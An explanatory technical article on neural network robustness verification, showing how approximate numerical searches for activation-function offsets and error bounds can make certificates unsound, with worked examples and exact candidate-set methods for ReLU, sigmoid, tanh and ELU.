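# How numerical optimisation can make neural network robustness certificates unsound

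## Robustness certificates and the bounds they depend on

A robustness certificate is a claim, meant to be backed by a proof, that a neural network's answer cannot change for any input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers want certificates because small changes to an input can change a trained network's answer. For example, slight vandalism to a stop sign can make an autonomous vehicle miss it (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). An input altered slightly so that the network's answer changes is called an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, since even a small neighbourhood of one photograph contains far more images than anyone could run through the network. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software, verification determines whether any input in a declared set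 can change the output and produces a certificate, whereas testing produces a score.

Verifiers, the programs that produce certificates, compute maxima and minima, such as the highest value a function takes over a range or the lowest value an output can reach. Some of these have exact formulas. For others, the verifier runs a numerical search (a root finder, a gradient method, random sampling), which may stop short of the true maximum or minimum. A certificate that relies on such a value can be false even when every other step is correct.

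### What a certificate claims

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W and adds constants c. Every layer except the last then applies a one-variable nonlinear function f, the activation function, to each number separately, so it turns a list n into f(Wn + c). Each number that goes through f belongs to one neuron. A very common choice of f is ReLU, which returns max(0, x); tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped alternatives. Convolutional networks fit the same description, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication.

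A classifier has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output. The margin between that class and a rival is the difference between their two outputs. The answer stays the same as long as the margin over every rival stays positive. To certify the answer at an input x₀ for a distance ε, a verifier therefore has to show that, for each rival class,

minimum of the margin over all inputs within ε of x₀ > 0.

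The ball of radius ε around x₀ is the set of inputs within distance ε of x₀. "Distance" often means the largest change to any single input number. The ball is then a box, in which each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. A typical test on images of handwritten digits uses ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white.

The verifier does not have to find the minimum itself. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) sets out, a lower bound on each margin is enough, provided that all the bounds come out positive. (Another technique, randomized smoothing, gives guarantees that hold only with some probability.)

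### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case and never answers "unknown". A sound verifier that often answers "unknown" is less useful, but the certificates it does issue are just as trustworthy.

In an example from Albarghouthi, a verifier works out that a network's first output always lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and its second between 0.3 and 0.4. The second is always larger, so the answer is safe. If the second range were instead 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges would overlap and the verifier could not certify the answer. That would not show the network is fragile, because the ranges may include values that the network never produces.

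Complete verifiers can be slow because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, noted that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. Later complete verifiers handle much larger networks by branch and bound. They compute a fast, loose bound, and where it fails they split the problem into cases and bound each case again. PyRAT is one of these verifiers. Its developers write in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that its output bounds always contain the true range and that, for ReLU networks, it always reaches a true or false result given enough time.

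That yearly competition penalises wrong results more than it rewards correct ones. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points, so one false certificate cancels the points from fifteen correct ones.

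SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, bases its certificates on numerical search. It samples the input region, improves the most promising samples with standard optimisers, and uses the most extreme outputs it finds as the bounds. Its developer acknowledges that these bounds fall inside the true range, so its proofs are "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited it with 204 proofs in the main track and recorded two incorrect results or missing counterexamples. This low count is limited evidence that the proofs are correct, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, and when tools disagree, a proof counts as wrong only if a rival tool produces a valid counterexample.

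### From intervals to lines

Interval arithmetic is the sound method that needs the least computation. The verifier starts with a range for each input number and computes the range of each weighted sum in the first layer, swapping the two ends of an input's range wherever its weight is negative. This gives each neuron an input interval [l, u] that contains every value that can reach its activation function. ReLU never decreases, so its outputs lie between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and the verifier uses these ranges as inputs to the next layer.

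Intervals are sound but forgetful. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the margin

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The two ReLU terms add up to |x|, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and the answer is safe. Interval arithmetic gives only a range of 0 to 1 for each neuron's output, so its lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the verifier has to answer "unknown". The bound is loose because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons cannot both reach 1 for the same x.

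Straight lines keep track of x. A linear relaxation is a pair of lines that enclose the activation function from below and above over its input interval. For the upper line, with slope m and offset b, the requirement is

f(x) ≤ mx + b for every x in [l, u].

Moving mx to the other side shows that b must be at least f(x) − mx at every point of the interval. The smallest offset that works is therefore

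b(m) = max over [l, u] of f(x) − mx.

The same formula gives the lower line, with a minimum in place of the maximum. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, base their verification method, SLiR, on this formula. It is useful because any slope gives a valid line if the offset is correct. A poor slope only loosens the bound, so a verifier can tune slopes by gradient descent, but an incorrect offset can make the bound invalid.

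The calculation for ReLU on [−1, 1] fits in a small table because the function ReLU(x) − mx is linear on either side of zero, so it reaches its highest and lowest values at −1, 0 or 1.

| Slope m | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 1 | Upper offset (largest) | Lower offset (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

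The tightest of the three upper lines is (x + 1)/2, with slope 0.5 and offset 0.5. It touches ReLU at both ends of the interval. The lower offset is 0 for every slope between 0 and 1, so any line through the origin with such a slope stays at or below ReLU. Zhang and colleagues choose slope 1 when u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the line and ReLU.

In the small network, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Their sum is at most 1, because the x terms cancel. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is its true minimum, and the verifier can certify the answer.

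### Combining the lines layer by layer

Real networks have many layers, and bound propagation handles them by working backwards from the output. The steps are these:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each neuron's output with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
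3. The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the numbers entering that layer's activation functions. Those numbers are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute them and return to step 2.
4. Stop when only the network's own inputs remain.

What comes out is a single linear function, w·x + d, that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum needs no search. If each input number can move by at most ε, the worst case moves every one of them in the harmful direction, and the minimum is

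w·x₀ + d − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

For other distance measures, a different norm of w replaces the sum in brackets. If the result is positive, the verifier issues a certificate; otherwise it returns "unknown".

Zhang and colleagues point out that a verifier gets a better bound on the margin if it first subtracts the rival class's last-layer weights from the right class's, then bounds the difference as one quantity. It is also sound to compute a lower bound for the right class and an upper bound for the rival separately, then subtract, but the resulting bound is looser.

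Step 2 needs the input interval of every neuron because the lines must enclose the activation function over that interval. The verifier gets these intervals by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron as if it were an output, starting from the first layer. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. Later intervals are computed from earlier ones, so if a wrong offset makes an early interval too narrow, the verifier fits later lines over ranges that leave out values the network can produce.

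Even correct bounds can leave an image's robustness undecided. Kern and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found no adversarial example for 92 of 100 images. SLiR certified 75 of those 92. The other 17 had neither a counterexample nor a proof, and computing tighter offsets is a tempting way to reduce that number.

This general scheme goes back to CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, handled only ReLU and required the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. CROWN accepts any activation function that can be enclosed between two lines, and the paper gives these lines for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan. Letting the two slopes differ raised the certified distances by up to 26 per cent. To find the largest distance it can certify for an input, CROWN repeatedly adjusts ε, raising it if the margin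 bound is positive and lowering it if not. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, this took about a minute on one processor core.

α,β-CROWN, which extends CROWN with slope tuning and branch and bound, won every verification competition from 2021 to 2025, according to Kern and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues report that it came first again in 2026, in both tracks.

### Where maxima and minima enter

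The offsets are the most numerous. Every neuron needs a maximum for its upper line and a minimum for its lower one, and a verifier that tunes slopes needs new ones after each adjustment. In the small network above, the bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2b, where b is the upper offset at slope 0.5, so any error in b reaches the certificate doubled. For ReLU the offset is a matter of checking three points. For tanh, CROWN already needed a numerical search in 2018: when the input interval crosses zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again further right, and the authors found the point of contact by binary search. (Computers also carry out all of these formulas in finite precision, so rounding adds an error of its own.)

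Some verifiers replace the activation function with a simple function plus or minus an error bound. For example, Albarghouthi replaces ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] with 0.5x + 0.25, plus or minus 0.25. The error bound is again an extremum, the largest gap between the activation function and its replacement anywhere on the interval, and this is also true when the replacement is a polynomial.

A certificate can also use a Lipschitz constant instead of lines. This is a number L for which the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the margin at x₀ is 3 and its Lipschitz constant is 6, no input closer to x₀ than 3/6 = 0.5 can reduce the margin to zero. To find the smallest valid L, we divide the change in the margin between two inputs by the distance between them, and take the maximum over all pairs of inputs in the region. The CLEVER score, a well-known robustness measure,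 estimates this kind of quantity statistically. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects how robust different networks are and scales to large ones, but they do not accept it as a certified bound.

One can also compute the distance from x₀ to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, by minimising the distance to a misclassified input. This minimum is the largest certificate that x₀ can have. An attack that finds a misclassified input at distance 0.3 proves that no certificate can extend beyond 0.3. It does not certify any smaller distance, because the attack may have missed a closer misclassified input.

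## Why an approximate maximum or minimum errs in the unsafe direction

Suppose a verifier needs the highest value that a function g takes on an interval, and a search has tried some points and kept the best one, x̂. Since x̂ lies in the interval,

g(x̂) ≤ max over [l, u] of g(x).

This holds whether the search ran for one step or a million, and whether it climbed the right peak or the wrong one. Its answer is either exactly right or too low. An upper line needs an offset at least as large as the true maximum, so any error the search makes pushes the line down into the curve it is supposed to stay above. With a minimum the signs flip: the search's answer is too high, and so is the lower line. Lipschitz constants are maxima as well, so a search makes them too small and the certified distance too large. (Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, also approaches it from below.)

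The same inequality is safe for an attack, because a single input with a negative margin refutes a certificate, even if some other input is worse. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) couples a numerical attack with a proof procedure, since even a failed attack can return a useful point.

Control engineers faced this problem long before neural network verification existed. Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *Global Optimization in Control System Analysis and Design*, compare two uses of minimisation. If an engineer is trying to find a system's worst performance over all possible values of its uncertain parameters, a local minimum might miss values that make the system unstable, and trusting it is "potentially disastrous". If the engineer is choosing settings for a controller, a local minimum only means a design somewhat worse than the best one, which is usually acceptable.

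For each neuron, a verifier chooses the slope of a line, which is design because any slope gives a valid line once the offset is right, and then computes the offset, which is worst-case analysis. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H∞ synthesis* (2025) describes how control engineers separate these two kinds of work. They use fast local searches to find bad parameter values while tuning the controller, then check robustness with a separate analysis, generally branch and bound, that gives guaranteed bounds.

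### A false certificate from one curve

Take a network with one input x and one neuron, whose activation function is the polynomial

q(x) = −x⁴ + 2x² + 0.5x,

and let the margin be 1 − q(x). At x₀ = 0 the margin is 1. The verifier wants to certify the answer up to distance 1.5, so the input interval is [−1.5, 1.5]. With a flat upper line (slope 0), the offset is simply the maximum of q, and the smallest margin is 1 minus that maximum.

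Suppose the verifier searches for the maximum by gradient ascent from x = −1, with steps of 0.1 times the gradient, q′(x) = −4x³ + 4x + 0.5. The gradient at the start is 0.5, so the first step moves x to −0.95, and the next two move it to about −0.937 and −0.933. After ten steps the gradient is about 0.00001 and x has settled near −0.930, where q ≈ 0.517. The verifier therefore computes a minimum margin of 0.483 and issues a certificate.

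The certificate is false because the curve has a higher peak near x = 1.057, where q ≈ 1.515 and the margin is −0.515. The answer changes at x ≈ 0.654, less than half the certified distance, and doesn't change back until x ≈ 1.35.

| x | q(x) | Margin | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.3125 | 2.3125 | left end of the interval |
| −0.930 | 0.517 | 0.483 | lower peak, where gradient ascent stops |
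| −0.127 | −0.032 | 1.032 | bottom of the valley between the peaks |
| 1.057 | 1.515 | −0.515 | true maximum of q |
| 1.5 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 | right end of the interval |

Newton's method can do worse. It searches for a zero of q′ by repeatedly following the tangent to q′ down to the axis. Started at 0, the centre of the ball and a natural first guess, it moves to −0.125 and then to −0.127, where q′ is zero because q has a local minimum. The reported minimum margin would be 1.032, which is larger than the margin at x₀ itself. Checking q at the starting point and the two ends as well would expose the error, but the largest of those values is q(1.5) = 0.1875, so the verifier would still report a comfortable margin of 0.8125.

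### Location errors and missed candidates

An offset can be too small because the search found the right peak but stopped slightly to one side of it, or because it missed that peak entirely.

The first error is cheap because a smooth curve is flat at its top. If x* is a maximum inside the interval then g′(x*) = 0, so the linear term of the Taylor expansion around x* vanishes and only the quadratic term matters. For a point x at distance δ from x*,

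g(x*) − g(x) ≤ ½Mδ²,

where M is a bound on the size of the second derivative between the two points. For the example, q″(x) = −12x² + 4, which never exceeds 23 in size on [−1.5, 1.5]. Finding the right-hand peak to within 0.01 therefore costs at most ½ × 23 × 0.0001 = 0.00115. (The actual loss is about 0.0005.) Finding it to within 0.001 costs a hundred times less. A verifier can add ½Mδ² to the offset and be safe, provided it has proved that the true maximum lies within δ of the point it found.

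The formula applies only when the derivative at x* is zero. If the maximum is at an end of the interval, or at a corner like the one in ReLU, the curve can have a slope there, in which case the loss is proportional to δ instead of δ². Such points are usually known in advance, so the verifier can evaluate them directly.

Flatness also limits how precisely any search can locate a peak. According to *One Dimensional Minimization*, a chapter in the manual for the GNU Scientific Library's free numerical routines, the quadratic term is lost to rounding once x is close enough to x*, so the error in the location is roughly the square root of the machine's relative precision. In double precision, that leaves about eight correct digits out of sixteen. This does little harm here because the error in the peak's height scales with the square of the error in its location. Squaring 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁻¹⁶, so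 the height is almost as accurate as the computer can represent.

When the search misses the highest peak, its settings don't limit the error. In the example, gradient ascent fell short by 0.998, nearly 900 times the allowance of 0.00115. If the right-hand peak were raised to a height of 100 and the curve to the left of zero stayed the same, the run from x = −1 would take the same steps and return the same answer of 0.517, which would now be too low by more than 99. A safety margin large enough to cover a missed peak would have to depend on the peak's height, which is what the verifier was trying to find.

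### What a converged search proves

According to the same GNU Scientific Library chapter, when a search area contains several minima, the routine returns the first one it finds. It is hard to predict which one this will be, and in most cases the user gets no error message.

Its simplest routine, golden-section search, can discard the true maximum without raising an error. The routine minimises, so the verifier passes it −q. It also needs a starting guess at which the function is lower than at both ends of the interval. The guess x = −1 meets this condition, because −q is −0.5 there, 1.3125 at the left end and −0.1875 at the right end. The routine then tries a point in the longer of the two subintervals, about 38 per cent of the way from the guess to the far end. At that point, x ≈ −0.045, −q is about 0.018. Because this is higher than −0.5, the routine discards everything to the right of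 −0.045, including the true maximum of q. It then converges on x ≈ −0.930 and reports success, which is correct only in the sense that the final interval contains a local minimum of −q.

With a tighter tolerance, the search reports a margin of 0.48325 instead of 0.483, but it is still at the wrong peak. The tolerance controls only how closely the search approaches the critical point it is already heading for. A small gradient doesn't show that the search has found the right peak either, because the gradient is zero at both peaks of q and at the valley between them. A second-derivative test would rule out the valley, where q″ is positive, but both peaks would pass it.

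Restarts make this error less likely but cannot rule it out. Gradient ascent with small steps ends at the lower peak from any starting point to the left of −0.127, a region that makes up 46 per cent of the interval. One random start therefore fails 46 per cent of the time, and ten independent starts all fail about once in 2,500 attempts. The digit classifiers that *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) uses as benchmarks have 2,608 neurons each. If every neuron posed this problem once, ten starts per neuron would still leave about one wrong offset per network. This estimate also depends on knowing what share of starting points leads to each peak, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar function. If the peak is narrow enough, any fixed number of restarts can miss it.

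All three remedies have the same difficulty. A search evaluates the function at finitely many points, and infinitely many functions agree at those points but differ in between, some with a tall spike that the search would miss. This remains true even if the search also uses derivatives at those points. According to the GNU Scientific Library's *Caveats* page for functions of several variables, there is "no way to determine" whether a minimum found by its algorithms is global.

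Settling the question requires information about the whole interval. For q, it is enough to know that q′ is a cubic and so has at most three zeros. A verifier that has found the zeros −0.930, −0.127 and 1.057 has found them all, and it only has to compare q at these points and at the two ends of the interval. For polynomials of higher degree, Sturm sequences can count the zeros in an interval. A proved limit on how fast the function can change also gives information about the whole interval.

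### Four classes of global search

Neumaier (2004), in *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction*, sorts search methods by how much they guarantee.

| Class | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | None if the search gets stuck at a local optimum | Gradient descent; a fixed grid of samples |
| Asymptotically complete | Reaches the global optimum, or does so with probability one, if it runs forever, but cannot tell when it has | An endlessly refined grid; endless random restarts |
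| Complete | Reaches the global optimum, assuming exact arithmetic, and knows after finite time that it is within tolerance | Branch and bound with valid bounds |
| Rigorous | As for complete, but also with rounding errors, except that nearly degenerate problems may exceed the tolerance | Interval branch and bound with outward rounding |

Here, "complete" describes the search for a maximum or minimum, not the verifier. A complete verifier can still give a wrong answer if it takes its offsets from an incomplete search.

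For certificates, the important distinction is between the second class and the third. Every real run of an asymptotically complete method has to stop, and the user is then left with the best value found so far, which is not a guarantee. Simulated annealing, which moves at random and accepts bad moves less and less often, has this problem. Balakrishnan and Boyd point out that it keeps no upper and lower bounds on the optimum and so has no stopping criterion. They rule it out for robustness analysis, though they note that it has produced excellent circuit designs.

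Sampling can also lead to a false certificate, even when it finds the right peak. In the example, a grid with spacing 0.5 includes x = 1, where q = 1.5, only 0.015 below the true maximum. But if the margin were 1.51 − q(x), its minimum over the grid would be 0.01 while its true minimum would be negative, and the verifier would issue a false certificate. SobolBox, the competition entrant that takes its bounds from samples and local optimisation, belongs in the incomplete class for the same reason.

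Branch and bound gets its guarantee by computing a lower and an upper bound on the maximum over each piece of the interval. The lower bound is the function's value at some point in the piece. At each stage the algorithm splits the piece with the highest upper bound, then discards any piece whose upper bound is below the best value found so far.

Interval arithmetic can give an upper bound for q on each piece by using the smallest x⁴, the largest x² and the largest x. On [0, 1.5] this gives 0 + 4.5 + 0.75 = 5.25, and on [−1.5, 0] it gives 4.5. Evaluating q at the midpoint of the right half, x = 0.75, gives 1.184. After one split, the verifier has therefore bounded the maximum between 1.184 and 5.25, and it must refuse the certificate because 1.184 is more than 1. To find a tight offset as well, it keeps splitting. A later midpoint, x = 1.125, gives 1.492. Once the pieces to the left of zero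 are no more than 0.1875 wide, each has an upper bound of at most 1.3. This is below 1.492, so the verifier can discard all of them, including the peak where gradient ascent got stuck.

The verifier can also stop early without risk, as long as it uses the upper bound and not the best value found. An offset of 5.25, for example, is valid but nearly useless. Balakrishnan and Boyd prove that the algorithm finishes after finitely many splits if the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero with the size of the pieces, but they warn that it may take unacceptably long even on some simple problems. They estimate that with m variables, halving the size of the smallest piece can take 2ᵐ times as many splits. This is not a problem for one neuron's offset, where m is 1. Applying the algorithm naively to the 784 pixels of a small image is impractical, which is one reason verifiers break the network problem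 into many one-dimensional ones.

### Whether the errors are too small to matter

The error from approximate optimisation can be very small for real activation functions. Paulsen and Wang observe that these functions typically have few local minima, and that the gap between such a function and a straight line therefore has few as well. They sample the gap at evenly spaced points, then start a standard gradient-based optimiser, L-BFGS-B, from the best sample. The result is typically within 10⁻⁸ of the true value. If all 2,608 offsets in one of their digit classifiers were short by that much, and each reached the margin with weight 1, the total error would be about 0.00003. Paulsen and Wang still call this step unsound, and they have a solver prove every bounding line before the verifier uses it.

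Looseness elsewhere in the verifier can hide much larger errors. Let μ be the true minimum margin and s the slack, meaning the amount by which a sound verifier's lower bound falls short of μ. If wrong offsets raise that bound by e, the verifier reports

μ − s + e.

The certificate can be false only when e exceeds s, because otherwise the reported number is at or below μ and a positive result is true.

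In practice s is often large. Kern and colleagues tested a digit classifier with the activation function AtanSq, arctan(x)² − x. Their attack found no adversarial example for 88 of 100 images, but SLiR certified only 25 of those 88. On a colour-image classifier with the activation function LiSHT, the attack found no adversarial example for 56 images, and SLiR certified none of them. Some of the uncertified images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, since it is also a numerical search. But much of the gap between the two results is probably due to slack, and a verifier with that much slack could get many offsets slightly wrong without issuing a false certificate, so a test that looked only for false certificates would miss these errors.

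Slack does not guarantee that a certificate is sound. To check that the error e is smaller than the slack s, the verifier would have to know μ, and then it would not need a bound. Developers of verifiers also try to remove slack. On the same AtanSq images, α-CROWN certified 3 after tuning its slopes, compared with SLiR's 25, and branch and bound reduces the slack further with every split. An offset error that was harmless in a loose verifier can produce a false certificate in a tighter one. The quartic example had no slack, because the flat line's bound on the margin is exact.

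Slope tuning makes the problem worse because it favours slopes at which the offset search fails. In the quartic example with slope 0.5, the function to maximise is q(x) − 0.5x = −x⁴ + 2x². Its two peaks have the same height, so a search from x = −1 finds the correct offset of 1. The upper line, 0.5x + 1, reaches 1.75 at the right end of the interval, so the bound on the margin is −0.75 and the verifier correctly returns "unknown". If the verifier then tunes the slope down to 0, the true bound rises only to −0.515. But the search still finds the left-hand peak, which is now the lower one, so the reported bound rises to 0.483. A tuner that uses only the reported bound will therefore prefer slope 0 to slope 0.5.

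The network may also come from someone who wants it to pass verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) considers a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and an attacker who builds the network so that the verifier overlooks its fragility. CROWN's linear bounds are usually loose, but the paper shows that an attacker who can alter the architecture or weights can make CROWN give wrong results through rounding error alone. A missed peak can give such an attacker an error to exploit that is many orders of magnitude larger than a rounding error.

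## Complete candidate sets for piecewise-linear and S-shaped activations

For many activation functions, a verifier can compute the exact offset without a search, by evaluating a handful of points. This works because, by elementary calculus, any continuous function g on an interval [l, u] reaches its maximum, and likewise its minimum, at an end of the interval, at a kink (a point where g has no derivative) or at a point where g′ is zero.

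To prove it, note that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always has a maximum, and let x* be a point where g reaches it. If x* is an end or a kink, there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise g has a derivative at x*, which is the limit of the ratio

(g(x) − g(x*)) / (x − x*)

as x approaches x*. The numerator is never positive, because g(x*) is the maximum. For x to the right of x* the denominator is positive, so the ratio is zero or less. For x to the left the denominator is negative, so the ratio is zero or more. Both sides have the same limit, which can only be zero. For the minimum, apply the argument to −g.

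If there are finitely many of these points and the verifier has all of them, they form a complete candidate set, and the largest value of g among them is the maximum.

An extra candidate inside the interval does no harm because g can't exceed its maximum there, so the verifier doesn't have to distinguish local maxima from local minima. An extra candidate outside the interval can raise an upper offset, which loosens the line but leaves it valid. A missing candidate can make the offset too small and the line invalid.

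Sometimes g is constant over a stretch, so infinitely many points have zero derivative. For example, when m = 0, ReLU(x) − mx is zero at every negative x. Since g has the same value throughout the stretch, checking either end is enough.

### Piecewise-linear functions and jumps

If f consists of finitely many straight pieces, then f(x) − mx is also straight on each piece, so it reaches its maximum and minimum on that piece at the ends. The breakpoints and the ends of the input interval are therefore a complete candidate set. They don't depend on m, so a verifier that tunes slopes can collect them once and reuse them for every slope.

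Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, prove a stronger result. They take the endpoints of each linear piece of the graph of f over [l, u] and form their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. This hull is also the smallest convex region that contains the graph over that interval, so no convex enclosure that treats the neuron on its own can be tighter. For example, hard tanh returns x between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. On [−2, 2] the points are (−2, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The upper edge of the hull rises from (−2, −1) to (1, 1) with slope 2/3, then runs flat to (2, 1).

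The theorem requires continuity, and some activation functions jump. The unit step function is 0 for negative x and 1 from zero onwards. On [−1, 1] with slope 0.5, the values of f(x) − 0.5x are:

| Where | f(x) − 0.5x |
|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0.5 |
| just to the left of 0 | approaches 0 |
| x = 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 0.5 |

The correct lower offset is 0, which the function approaches but never reaches. A verifier that evaluates f only at −1, 0 and 1 would get 0.5 instead. Its lower line, 0.5x + 0.5, is 0.25 at x = −0.5, where the step function is 0. The verifier therefore needs the left and right limits of f at each jump. Antal and colleagues include both limits in their set of points, and so do Kern and colleagues. Kern and colleagues also need them for the piecewise-linear envelopes that SLiR builds around other functions, since these envelopes can jump too.

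The interval must also be bounded. If a ReLU neuron's input has no lower limit, every line with a positive slope falls below zero far enough to the left, so no offset makes it a valid upper line. Antal and colleagues derive the valid enclosures for such cases separately. For hard tanh with no lower limit and an upper limit u between −1 and 1, the only remaining upper constraint is the flat line at height u.

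### Replacing ReLU with a quadratic

Kinks are easy to overlook when a verifier compares ReLU with a smooth function. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, replace each neuron's activation function with a quadratic g, then add an interval that covers the error

d(x) = ReLU(x) − g(x).

The method describes the possible values in the network by polynomials whose variables range from −1 to 1. Applying a quadratic to a polynomial gives another polynomial, so the method can represent curved relations that straight lines can't. Soundness depends on the error interval, which has to contain every value of d on [l, u]. The choice of g doesn't affect soundness, and one option fits g to ten sampled points.

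For a ReLU neuron whose input can have either sign, one option is to require g(l) = 0, g′(l) = 0 and g(u) = u. The solution is

g(x) = u(x − l)² / (u − l)².

To bound the error, Kochdumper and colleagues split the interval at zero. On the left d is −g(x), and on the right it is x − g(x). Both are quadratics, and the derivative of a quadratic is a straight line with one zero. The candidates are therefore l, 0, u and, for each piece, the point of zero derivative if it lies in that piece. (A polynomial of higher degree can have several such points per piece, and the verifier would have to find them all.)

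On [−1, 1] the formula gives g(x) = 0.25(x + 1)². The error is −0.25(x + 1)² to the left of zero and −0.25(x − 1)² to the right. It is zero at both ends and falls to −0.25 at the kink, so its true range is [−0.25, 0].

Suppose a programmer omits the split, uses a solver to find the points where d′(x) = 0, and then adds the two ends. The derivative is −0.5(x + 1) on the left and −0.5(x − 1) on the right, so the only solutions are the ends themselves, −1 and 1. At the kink, the derivative jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 without ever being zero. Newton's method would also miss the kink, because it reaches −1 in one step from any negative starting point and 1 in one step from any positive one. Since d is zero at both ends, the verifier treats the quadratic and ReLU as identical on the interval.

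This leads directly to a false certificate. Take a network with one input x, one ReLU neuron and one neuron that squares its input, and let the margin be

ReLU(x) − 0.25(x + 1)² + 0.1.

Suppose x cannot exceed 1, as a pixel cannot be brighter than white, and the verifier has to certify the answer at x₀ = 1 up to distance 2. The input interval is [−1, 1]. After the verifier replaces ReLU with g, the two quadratics cancel and the margin becomes 0.1 + d(x). If the reported error is zero, the verifier computes a smallest margin of 0.1 and issues a certificate. But the true margin at x = 0 is 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15. The answer changes at x ≈ 0.368, which is less than a third of the certified distance from x₀. With the correct error range, the verifier gets a lower bound of −0.15 and returns "unknown".

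On [−1, 3] the quadratic is g(x) = 0.1875(x + 1)², and the verifier needs a kink and a zero-derivative point. The kink gives the lowest error, −0.1875. To the right of zero, d′(x) = 1 − 0.375(x + 1), which is zero at x = 5/3, where the error has its highest value, 0.3333. Leaving out either point spoils one side of the range:

| Candidates checked | Error range found on [−1, 1] | Error range found on [−1, 3] |
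|---|---|---|
| Ends only | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Ends and zero-derivative points | [0, 0] | [0, 0.3333] |
| Ends and kink | [−0.25, 0] | [−0.1875, 0] |
| All of them | [−0.25, 0] | [−0.1875, 0.3333] |

A verifier that checks the endpoints and the kink but not the point 5/3 fails when ReLU enters the margin with a negative weight. For example, if the margin is 0.1875(x + 1)² − ReLU(x) + 0.3, which equals 0.3 − d(x), and the verifier certifies x₀ = 1 up to distance 2, it reports a smallest margin of 0.3. The true margin is 0.05 at x₀ and −0.033 at x = 5/3.

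The same steps with general l and u give the exact error range. The lowest error is always −ul²/(u − l)², at the kink. The highest is (u + l)²/(4u) if u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise. Kochdumper and colleagues remark that their quadratic is very precise when the interval is nearly symmetric around zero and less so when one end is much further from zero than the other, and these formulas confirm it. On [−1, 1] the error range is 0.25 wide, half the width for the best pair of parallel lines. On [−1, 10] it is about 2.11 wide, compared with 0.91 for the lines.

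They therefore suggest computing several approximations in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error. This is safe as long as the error ranges are correct. If the code missed the kink, it would compute zero error for the quadratic on [−1, 1], and the selection step would choose the quadratic over any alternative with a correct error bound. Slope tuning has the same weakness.

### Exact offsets for sigmoid, tanh and ELU

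If f is differentiable on [l, u], it has no kinks there, and the only interior candidates are the points where the derivative of f(x) − mx is zero. These are the solutions of f′(x) = m, where the curve runs parallel to the line. Kern and colleagues state as a proposition that the exact upper offset b(m) is the largest value of f(x) − mx over these solutions and the two endpoints. The lower offset is the smallest value over the same points. The proposition is useful when a formula gives all the solutions and there are finitely many.

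The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has the derivative σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). If we write s for σ(x), setting the derivative equal to m gives the quadratic equation s(1 − s) = m, whose solutions are s = ½ ± √(¼ − m). Inverting the sigmoid then gives the x for each s.

The derivative of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x). Setting this equal to m and writing t for tanh(x) gives t² = 1 − m, so t = ±√(1 − m) and x = artanh(t), the inverse hyperbolic tangent of t.

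ELU equals x for positive x and e^x − 1 otherwise. Its derivative is e^x to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and the two pieces join smoothly. For a slope m between 0 and 1, the derivative equals m when e^x = m, so x = log m. When m = 1, f(x) − mx is constant for all x ≥ 0, so the point x = 0 represents that whole interval.

| Activation | Slopes with a solution | Interior candidates |
|---|---|---|
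| Sigmoid | 0 < m ≤ ¼ | log(s/(1 − s)) for s = ½ ± √(¼ − m) |
| Tanh | 0 < m ≤ 1 | artanh(√(1 − m)) and artanh(−√(1 − m)) |
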